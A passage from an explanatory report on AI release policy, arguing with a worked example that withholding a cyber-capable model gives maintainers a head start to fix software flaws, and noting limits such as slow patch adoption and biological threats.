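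These gaps are also based on models that companies had released. Developers of open models can train on a model's answers only if they can use the model. In Gan's example of two rival countries, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If anything like that is true of companies, withholding an ability keeps it scarce for longer than the usual gap. But a rival with a strong closed model of its own might release the same ability within weeks.

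### Using a head start to repair flaws

AISI warns that a shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The time helps only if defenders use it. If a company withholds a model for six months and nobody repairs anything, attackers will find the same flaws six months later.

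Suppose a withheld model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer gives the software's maintainers access to the model, and each month they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws.

| Months before attackers have a similar model | Flaws left with defenders' access | Flaws left without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 410 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 210 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 107 | 1,000 |

This kind of delay lowers total risk because the repairs are permanent. In the example, if the gap shrinks from eight months to five and a half (the midpoints of AISI's two estimates), attackers find about 293 flaws instead of 168.

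The example is optimistic because it counts a flaw as repaired once someone has written the correction, when the maintainers must also release it and users must install it. Users of the data compression tool in which OpenAI's agents found a flaw, for example, stayed exposed for months after its developers corrected the source code, because the developers didn't release a new version until they heard from OpenAI. Publishing a correction can also show attackers where to look, which puts users who are slow to update in more danger for a while.

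This case shows that a developer can use a model's hacking ability to get a flaw repaired in software that many others depend on. OpenAI also repaired the weaknesses in its own systems that its agents found. We can't tell from either example what share of important flaws defenders can repair within four to seven months. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many flaws a restricted model found, how many the maintainers fixed, and how many computers were running the fixed software when an open model caught up.

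The choice of defenders matters too. Large technology companies can quickly update software on their own machines, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody maintains. Small volunteer projects may have too few people to deal with hundreds of reports. A developer that wants to reduce risk by giving defenders a head start may have to pay for repairs as well as provide the model.

A head start is less useful against biological threats. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. A four-month head start would seldom be enough, so it is more important to keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of a model from the beginning, particularly if the developer intends to publish the weights.
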